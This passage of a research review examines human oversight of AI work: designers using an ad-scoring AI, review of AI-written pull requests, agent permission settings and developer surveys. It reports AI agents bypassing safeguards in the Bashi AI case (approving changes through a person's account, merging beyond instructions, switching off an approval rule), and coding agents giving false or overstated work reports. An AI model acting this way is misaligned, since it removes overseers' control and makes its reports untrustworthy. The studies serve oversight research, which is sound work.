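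The larger problem is that higher trust is an improvement only if the tool is accurate enough to justify it. One participant rated their trust in ordinary AI at 30% and in TW-AI at 70%. If both tools were right half the time, this participant would have gone from trusting AI 20 points too little to trusting it 20 points too much. Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong answers participants accepted with either tool.

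Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. Several AI systems may agree because they were trained on the same web pages, and a web search may then turn up those pages as confirmation. A company's own user research is a more independent check, if it covers the question. The prototype deals with early research and ideas, and Yoon and colleagues say images and finished interfaces will need other methods.

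### A score that can block a design

For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese advertising firm in 2024. In 2020, the firm had introduced a system, which the researchers call AdScoreAI, that predicts how well an advertisement will perform on measures such as how many viewers click on it and how many go on to buy or sign up. It doesn't generate images. Designers need a satisfactory prediction from it before they can deliver their work.

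The designer uploads several versions of an advertisement and compares their AI scores with that of the project's best-performing current advertisement. The designer can reject a high-scoring design if its quality is unsatisfactory, but normally can't deliver one that doesn't beat that benchmark. Designers submit about nine pieces a day, which normally go to the sales department without review by another designer.

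Designers deferred to the score when they were short of time or doubted their own taste. One said that a woman in her twenties making advertisements for men in their sixties would do better to rely on the AI. Another accepted anything above the benchmark because there was no time to do more. Designers could also cite a winning score instead of justifying their choice when the sales team asked why they had picked an image.

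The designers resisted when the score conflicted with what they could see. One of the most experienced lost all trust in the system after a picture of the Earth exploding scored well in a campaign aimed at women, and objected when the system favoured text that was hard to read. Another at first tried to get the highest possible scores, but began stopping at the benchmark after noticing that higher scores didn't reliably lead to better results. This designer seems to have learned from experience how far to trust the scores. But because of the rule, even sceptics had to keep adjusting a design until it won, and ten of the 12 designers complained about the time this took.

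Repeated adjustment can also make the score less informative. Suppose no version of a design is better than the benchmark, but prediction errors give each version a 20% chance of scoring above it. A designer who tries five versions has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one win. The chance would be lower if similar versions share the same errors, but a win after many small changes is still weaker evidence than a win on the first try. One designer admitted to using "non-essential strategies" to win when time was tight.

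The firm can see how its advertisements perform, an objective measure that most design work lacks. But it would struggle to calculate how often the AI wrongly blocks a design, because it doesn't normally run rejected designs. Designers can therefore find out when a chosen advertisement fails, but not when a rejected one would have succeeded. A score based on clicks and sales also doesn't distinguish advertisements that inform people from those that mislead them, so someone has to check for that separately.

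The study describes no formal rule about who is responsible for an advertisement that fails. Each design has one designer, and the client can send it back through the sales department. One designer said that the AI didn't take full responsibility but that its choice made them feel "backed up". The same designer pointed out that the AI was doing part of a designer's thinking, and another saw a disadvantage if designers couldn't explain their own choices. Designers seem to have been able to use the score as an explanation, but they still had to revise the design themselves.

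The designers also said the AI helped them decide between similar versions, gave inexperienced staff some guidance and made one designer more confident about proposing bold ideas. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes AdScoreAI, which is also the design firm's parent company, and a manager at the firm chose whom to invite. Both facts may have discouraged criticism. Ogawa and colleagues add that people who strongly disliked working with AI may already have left.

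### Who designers want to have the final say

If designers start to use agents as programmers do, the question of who makes the decisions will become more pressing. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) gave ten people in the UK a story about a team designing a hiking app with an imaginary AI agent. The participants said what they would want the agent to do at each point, then criticised the researchers' suggestions.

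The participants were happy for an agent to name files, sort reference images, take notes and keep track of tasks, but they wanted people to make the creative decisions. One objected to an agent that would turn a spoken idea into pictures without the designer's involvement. Another doubted that an AI could merge a team's sketches well, because it would miss what the team had said about them. How much freedom they would allow an agent depended on the stakes. One participant welcomed unexpected suggestions during open-ended exploration but not when carrying out a plan under pressure.

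Participants also disagreed about clients. Some would let clients describe ideas to the agent, while others wanted them only to view and comment on the work. The participants' main concern was to keep clients out of the creative process, but a client who can change a design through an AI might also bypass the person meant to check it.

The ten participants described what they wanted from an imaginary product, and seven of them were researchers by job title. The advertising designers used a real system, had little time for each piece and were required to beat the benchmark. Some who valued their own judgement still accepted the score because they had no time to question it.

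## Records of who reviews AI-written code

Many software teams leave public records of who reviewed their work, because GitHub and similar platforms log every pull request, comment, approval and merge. Few design teams leave such records. The software logs cover real projects over months or years, whereas most of the experiments lasted a few hours at most. But a logged approval doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading the change, or whether they read it at all.

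### A company that ordered double the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code, with no spending limit. The newest model of the period was Claude Opus 4.6, but the logs don't show which model each person used.

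The company reached its target in April 2026. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Automated review handled much of the extra work. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment than before.

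These percentages hide how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end, which the rounded shares divide up like this:

| | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

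The available measures of quality did not get worse. Reviewers and authors still merged most pull requests, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence because a company that approves changes automatically will merge most of them whatever their quality. Reversals are more informative because they happen after a fault has got through.

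### Emptier reviews or unnecessary ones

One explanation is that reviewers had too much to read and began approving changes they had barely looked at. The waiting times fit this. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the worst point and 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the rush. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review, not because people reviewed faster. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

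Another explanation is that many of the reviews were never needed. Half of all pull requests were approved without comment even before AI wrote much of the code. In the position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that teams should keep human approval for decisions that require it, such as high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code. If routine changes seldom contain a serious fault, people could make better use of the time they spend reviewing them.

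The steady rate of reversals fits the second explanation, but the rate could also have stayed steady because the AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch. That would mean human review had been useful and the company found a substitute for it.

Counting reversals also misses many faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and developers often repair faults with a new change instead. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, AI had multiplied each developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and pull requests overall by 1.8. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after an AI-written change merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature.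 That suggests busier authors more than faultier code, though the researchers couldn't match fixes to the files they repaired.

He et al. conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage. A company could learn more by having engineers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes it now approves automatically, and counting the serious faults they find.

Review seems to have declined because of the volume of work, rather than because reviewers especially trust AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. They wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The comparison is imperfect because the company may have labelled some kinds of change more readily than others. If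 volume is the cause, telling reviewers how often AI makes mistakes would not fix the decline.

### Why public projects report such different rates

Studies of public projects disagree about how often anyone reviews an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev, a large collection of GitHub pull requests. Of the 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular repositories, 39% had a review. Among the 9,616 in repositories where the collection also included human-written pull requests, 71% had a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones.

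Most of these reviewers were agents. Of the reviewed agent pull requests in the smaller group, 58% had comments only from agents, 34% from both agents and people, and 8% only from people. Overall, a person commented on 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written work.

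*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined merged pull requests in AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the pull request's author had formally reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

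A made-up example shows how that can happen. Ana opens 90 AI-written pull requests and 10 others, and colleagues review 70% of each kind. Ben opens 10 AI-written ones and 90 others, and colleagues review 90% of each kind. Pooling all the pull requests gives a review rate of 72% for the AI-written ones and 88% for the rest, even though neither developer got less review for using AI. Averaging the two developers' rates gives 80% for both kinds. The gap in the real data may have come from who uses AI most, not from how reviewers treat AI-written code.

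People who submit the most code seem to get the least review. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, a volume they attribute to automation. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests in the full sample, compared with about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in common use.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written pull requests.

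| Source | Pull requests | What counts as a review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents', popular repositories | A comment by a person or an agent | 39% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agents', repositories with human-written ones in the sample | The same | 71% |
| Duma and colleagues | The same as the row above | A comment by a person | 30% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, AI projects, no sign of AI use | A formal review by another person | About 80% |
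| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents', merged, early 2026 | A human review | About 86% |
| He and colleagues | One company, end of the study | A human review, with or without a comment | 68% |

Much of the disagreement comes from pull requests approved without comment. Duma and colleagues count these as unreviewed because they can't tell whether anyone read them. Under that rule, the human review rate at the company that He and colleagues studied would drop from 68% to 21%. A maintainer may also read a change carefully and merge it without leaving any record of the review.

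The studies also differ in whom they count as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who ran the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

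The share of pull requests with review records also depends on the mix of agents in the sample. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) had review records for 5.4% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those by GitHub's Copilot, which is more closely built into GitHub's review tools. At those rates, a sample split evenly between the two agents would have review records for 28% of its pull requests, while one that was 90% Codex would have them for 10%.

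All these samples cover a small part of the activity. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, whereas AIDev held about 930,000 in total when its creators described it. Projects can also turn pull requests off on GitHub, which removes them from later samples, and these projects may be the ones where unwanted AI contributions caused the most trouble.

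### Whether projects skip review when the risk is low

Projects may skip review mainly for changes they consider low-risk, such as those that only add tests or refactor code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. The overall review rates can't show whether this happens, because they combine all kinds of changes.

Even if they do, they may misjudge the risk. A faulty test can let faults through for as long as the team relies on it, even though it doesn't break the product when it merges. A refactoring that changes behaviour is also a typical silent defect, since nobody expects a difference.

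Some clearly risky changes also go unreviewed. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) covers pull requests that change both an application and the systems that test or release it. If an agent alters the automated checks, passing them is no longer the same evidence that the code works. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests of this kind were merged without human inspection. Among outside contributors with no special rights in a project, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. If a person's change had an 80% chance of review, an agent's would have about a 59% chance.

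### Reviewers who approve more over time

Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer agent changes were going unreviewed, but individual reviews may have become less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev, covering 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The rest asked for changes or only commented, so low approval rates don't mean that most pull requests failed. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

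In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human-written ones in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often, so they weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were becoming habituated, because comments fell most among those whose approval rates rose most. Better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write about. The agents were all updated during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. However, approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the date, which makes it less likely that better agents explain the whole change. Approval could also have risen with experience because reviewers learned which tasks to give an agent.

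The time stamps don't show how carefully reviewers read the code. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is counted from the opening of the pull request, so it includes waiting as well as reading. A reviewer who left a change overnight and then approved it in ten seconds would appear to have been slow and careful.

### Approvals that an agent submitted

Most of these studies assume that an approval from a person's account came from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) tested that assumption at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes loan-analysis software. The company was preparing for an outside audit of its security controls and needed to show how each change had reached the product. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

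From 3 October 2026, GitHub's settings blocked any change to the main version unless an account other than the author's had approved it and the required test had passed. In the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main version, excluding routine bot updates, and all of them met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and saved transcripts show that agent sessions submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it through an engineer's account. GitHub's records look as if one person wrote the code and another approved it.

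In those 71 cases, Manji had made some of the decisions and told a session to pass them on, and had left others to the sessions, but kept no record of which were which. The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers, one of whom told Manji that agents drafted the reviews and the engineer checked their findings.

The sessions could also merge pull requests and change the approval rule. In August, an agent told only to do research and report back merged two pull requests. In September, a session switched off the approval rule for administrators, and it and its helper agents merged nine pull requests before switching the rule back on. In October, another session merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Tests on six of them began about 8 to 11 minutes later, and all six passed. The seven merges went into working branches that the rule didn't cover, and the combined change was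 approved and tested before it reached the main version.

Manji directed the agents, manages Bashi AI's other two engineers and chose which incidents to report, so the case can't show how common such approvals are. But a study could count all 263 changes as human-reviewed and be wrong about an unknown number of them. Researchers can filter out bot accounts, but an agent using a person's account is harder to detect. If they instead count silent approvals as no review, they will undercount human review, because some people read the code and have nothing to add.

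### Letting the agent run and stopping it

People also supervise agents before there is a pull request to review. Users can have Claude Code ask permission before it runs a command or edits a file, or let it proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined how users' approval and interruption habits change with experience.

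New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners tend to check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

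That explanation is plausible, but a turn may contain more work when the agent doesn't have to stop for permission. If a beginner's turn includes 5 actions and an experienced user's includes 20, a beginner who interrupts 5% of turns interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so once per 222. The experienced user would interrupt more turns but supervise each action less closely. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people stopped the agent in time or how many mistakes they missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

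Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company took this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, although it said most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Like any acceptance rate, the figure can't show which users were paying attention.

Anthropic used the figure to support making auto mode, which asks users for permission less often, the default on several of its plans. Future records will therefore be weaker evidence of trust, because a user who lets the agent run may only have kept the default setting.

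### Reports that claim more than the agent did

Someone who lets an agent run for an hour usually starts checking its work by reading its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports, from real conversations between developers and agents, with the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) had at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 had three or more.

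The researchers also examined 339 claims that the agent admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated its success. The rest misdescribed what the agent had seen or done, credited work to the wrong place or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. A developer who checked only that the tests had passed or that the code had changed would have found nothing wrong in either case.

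When users did object, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These figures cover only problems that somebody noticed, so a false claim that nobody challenges adds no recorded time, even if it later causes a failure.

One wrong claim is enough to put a report in the 37%, and some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the figure doesn't mean that over a third of the agents' work was faulty. The researchers also don't say how many of the faulty reports people believed. But the finding matters for anyone who reviews by reading summaries, because a reviewer who is falsely told that a problem is fixed has no reason to look for it.

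Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were right. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Someone who has only the report can't check it against those records.

### What remains hidden after a merge

Merged changes can also fail to work as promised. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and the other nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. All 30 would count as successes in a study that measured quality by merges. The researchers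 chose only changes that also modified the tests, so the proportions may not apply to other agent work.

Projects were also more likely to accept a speed improvement from an agent with a good record in the same project. They accepted between 31% and 37% of these changes from agents with the weakest records, and 70% from those with the strongest. That could be justified trust, but the record consists of earlier merges, some of which may contain faults that nobody has found.

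Logs are also a poor measure of whether anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per 1,000 lines had fallen by about half or more since early 2024. Comments are a rough sign of attention, and the rate falls when pull requests get longer, even if reviewers write as many comments on each one. Reviewers can also comment on variable names without understanding what the program does.

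Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research work to explain it without AI help. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail this test, 17 randomly chosen audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No laboratory has yet tried the scheme.

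## What developers say they trust, check and delegate

Logs can show that a developer approved a change, but not whether they trusted the code or why they left an agent to work alone. Researchers have asked developers about both. Developers mostly described their habits rather than single decisions, and they may remember those habits as better than they are.

### Agents spread while trust falls

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 31% said they used AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% said they did, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

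*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports that 60% of developers in the 2025 survey viewed AI tools favourably, down from over 70% in earlier years. More developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it, and most were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Each year's survey reaches different people, though, so the average opinion could have fallen without anyone changing their mind if AI tools spread from enthusiasts to their reluctant colleagues.

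*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026. Technical debt means shortcuts that make later changes harder. Nearly all respondents (93.4%) used AI several times a day. When asked how often they verified AI code before using it, 55.5% said always and 34.3% said often. When asked how much they trusted AI code without modification, 44.5% said mostly or completely, and 25.6% said slightly or not at all.

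At least 34% of respondents must have given both answers, since 89.8 + 44.5 − 100 = 34.3. The two answers can be consistent. A developer can expect code to be right and still read it because the employer requires it or a fault would be expensive. The trust question also left out the code's purpose, so one person may have been thinking of a throwaway script and another of a payment system.

### What counts as checking

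The 89.8% covers very different amounts of checking. When Jahan and colleagues asked how people validated AI code before production, 78.1% ticked manual review, 46.0% automated tests and 32.8% review by a colleague. These shares are far higher than in O'Brien and colleagues' study of scientists, where automated tests and review by another person rarely came up.

The two groups do different work, but the questions also differed. A list of options reminds people of checks they make only now and then, and ticking a box takes little effort. People answering an open question about one task leave out checks that seem too obvious to mention. Neither survey gives a good estimate of how often developers run tests on typical AI-generated code.

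Answers can shift even within one questionnaire. In the Bangladeshi survey, 3.6% (5 people) said they rarely or never verified AI code, but 10.2% (14 people) ticked "rarely validate" in a later question about methods.

Developers can truthfully say they often check AI code and still leave some of it unchecked. Of the 20 respondents interviewed, one had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and still hadn't opened every file after two weeks of review. Another had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could verify what it did but not the underlying code. A third developer, in a written answer, described pushing AI code without review because of a deadline.

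O'Brien and colleagues asked scientists how confident they were in their evaluation of the AI's output, and found no reliable link between that confidence and the checks they reported. Scientists who were confident in the tool, or in their ability to do the task alone, tended to be confident in their evaluation too. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while the reverse was true of experienced programmers. If a manager asks a team how sure it is of its checking, the answer may mostly reflect how much the team trusts the tool.

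### Checking moves from writing to review

Programmers who write code by hand check much of it as they go, by thinking about what could go wrong with each line. When an assistant writes the code, they have to do more of that thinking afterward.

Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. They found that 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Participants also reported spending less time on most other tasks, and the balance of their work shifted modestly from creating towards verifying. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time goes into "supervisory engineering work", which means directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. Participants consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate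 without interruption and the mental effort tasks took.

Both questionnaires were open only to people using an AI assistant at the time. An engineer who had given up on the tools by April would therefore have been left out of the comparison, which probably makes the results look more positive. The study also ended before agents became common, and with agents, more of the checking happens at the end.

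Security shows what can go wrong when checking comes late. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers had just talked about security, but at least 12 of the 14 left it out of their first prompt. (The paper gives the number as 12 in one place and 14 in another.)

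Only two of the 14 engineers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One was reviewing code that let users update their profiles, and noticed that it took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the login session. Anyone could have changed someone else's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack the engineer hadn't thought of. The two came from different generations of programmers, and neither experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would notice a problem.

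Many of the engineers described AI in the interview as a junior colleague whose work needs supervision, but they didn't consistently supervise it in the coding session. One admitted to becoming "lazy with AI tools" and no longer reading line by line.

The setting may explain part of the lapse. Nothing depended on the code, and one participant who was satisfied with the result said he wouldn't have been in his actual job. No one did the tasks without AI, so the study can't show that these engineers would have thought of security sooner when writing by hand. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, developers left out the same protections with and without Copilot. But more now depends on the review, and an engineer who leaves security until then is relying on a review that may never take place.

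### What reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests. Most had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more.

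| Reviewers who said they | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
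| Find a statement of ownership among the most useful things to get up front | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests for an AI-written change than for a human-written one (65.0% vs. 52.1%), but less likely to accept tests as grounds for approval. This makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, because both may contain the same mistake. For example, an agent that treats a refund like a cancellation may write a test that expects the wrong total, and the faulty code will pass it.

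Reviewers also wanted a person who could answer for the code. Twice as many valued the ownership statement in the last row, "I can explain and maintain this change", for AI-written changes as for others. A named maintenance owner, however, mattered no more for AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers want evidence that somebody has accepted responsibility, which a name on a pull request doesn't provide.

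*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports further answers from what are evidently the same 239 people, so it isn't independent confirmation. If a refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged has passed its automated tests, 52.3% would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, but only 19.7% if an AI did. This was the largest gap among eight kinds of change. However, the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation, so the researchers treat the differences as upper bounds.

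These stated standards are hard to reconcile with what reviewers do in experiments. Microsoft engineers gave code the same ratings whether or not its author disclosed using AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite Singh and colleagues' experiment with 385 developers, in which labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. But more complex code led them to accept more of the wrong revisions.

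This may be partly because the survey asked about human and AI work side by side, which invites people to draw a contrast. Respondents may also have pictured a large pull request from a stranger, whereas the experiments changed only the label. Even in the survey, half of the respondents used the same main criterion for approving human and AI changes. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers think they should require than of what they do require when they are busy.

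### Who carries the review load

Of the 239 reviewers, 77.8% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9% and a minor one for another 34.8%.

Reviewers protect their time by setting conditions for AI-written changes. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the change to pass its tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description. About 65% were likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, generic description. Some also described writing short checklists instead of explaining their reasoning as they once had, because they saw no point in teaching someone who had pasted in a tool's output. Newcomers who used AI but understood the change could lose those explanations too.

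People who run agents themselves also have more to review. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, most often Claude Code. Most (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

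If agents take over the easier parts of the job, as machines did in the plants Bainbridge described, developers can have less work and still find supervising the agents tiring.

The load affects what people accept. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work agreed more strongly, though the link was weak (correlation 0.24). Line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produced, according to 69% of respondents, and 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't understand or no longer felt was theirs. Developers who approve code this way come close to admitting over-reliance, and trust has little to do with it, since they know they haven't fully understood the code.

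### Five levels of autonomy

Developers also have to decide how much an agent may do before anyone checks its work. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied where developers set that limit, using a five-level scale adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. The levels differ in who does the work and who has the final say.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Example: fixing a bug |
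|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Developer | Developer | The developer fixes the bug without AI |
| 2. Decision support | Developer | Developer, with AI suggestions | The AI suggests a cause and the developer writes the fix |
| 3. Consensual | Developer | AI or developer | The AI writes a fix that takes effect only if the developer approves it |
| 4. Monitored | AI, unless the developer vetoes | AI | The AI merges its fix unless the developer stops it |
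| 5. Full automation | AI | AI | The AI merges its fix and nobody has to look |

Two steps on this scale matter most. The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where the AI starts producing the work rather than only advising. The decision-making boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional. An inattentive developer delays the work at level 3, because changes wait for approval, but lets faults through at level 4, because changes proceed unless the developer stops them.

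Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. They split the answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks and labeled each with the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would allow.

The median was level 3, and in 74% of responses developers kept the final say (levels 1 to 3). In 10% they would accept having only a veto, and in 16% they would accept full automation. They allowed AI the most autonomy in testing, code review and security scanning, and less in design and planning. They allowed it the least in a group of tasks that included learning, communication and mentoring, about which one developer wrote, "Relationships are important".

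Developers' readiness to delegate testing and review to AI is a concern because teams use those tasks to catch faults in the rest of their work. Many developers saw AI as an extra safeguard in these tasks and still wanted a person to review the result. If overworked teams skip the human review, they will be relying on AI alone to catch faults.

### What moves the two boundaries

The developers also rated how accountable they felt for each task, how much they identified with it and how demanding it was. The results are odds ratios, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio below 1 means that developers who gave higher ratings were less willing to cross the boundary. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

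| Higher rating for | Letting AI act (level 2 to 3) | Letting AI decide (level 3 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | **0.82** (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | **0.78** (0.64–0.95) |
| Demands of the task | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | **1.20** (1.05–1.42) |

Only the ratios in bold are statistically significant, and the effects are modest. If a developer would otherwise have a 50% chance of letting AI act on a task, feeling more accountable by one standard deviation (a typical difference between ratings) lowers that chance to 45%. A 50% chance of letting AI decide falls to 44% when the developer identifies more with the task, and rises to 55% when the developer finds the task more demanding.

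The findings on accountability partly fit the prediction that people with more to lose will be more careful. Developers who felt answerable for a task preferred to do it themselves, and one reviewer said that approving a change "puts my name on it". But accountability had no detectable effect at the decision-making boundary, where a careful person would have most reason to keep control. The effect there may have been too small to detect, or developers who have accepted AI-made work may keep the final say more because they care about the craft than because they fear blame.

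More worryingly, developers were readier to give up their sign-off on work that took more mental effort, which is often where faults are hardest to see. One developer who would accept full automation loved coding but had "simply too much work to do". Choudhuri and colleagues warn that a team that measures only the volume of work can't tell drudgery from the hard tasks that build judgement, so under a deadline it will hand both to AI.

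Differences between developers mattered more than any of these ratings. The ratings, the type of task and traits such as tolerance for risk together explained about 10% of the variation at the action boundary and 7% at the decision-making boundary. Adding stable differences between developers raised these figures to 57% and 54%.

Wu and colleagues found something similar when they asked how much autonomy developers already gave their agents. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between activities for 2%, with the rest unexplained. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may influence these choices more than the stakes do, and note that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. Two people on the same team may therefore supervise the same kind of work very differently.

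### Whose preferences these are

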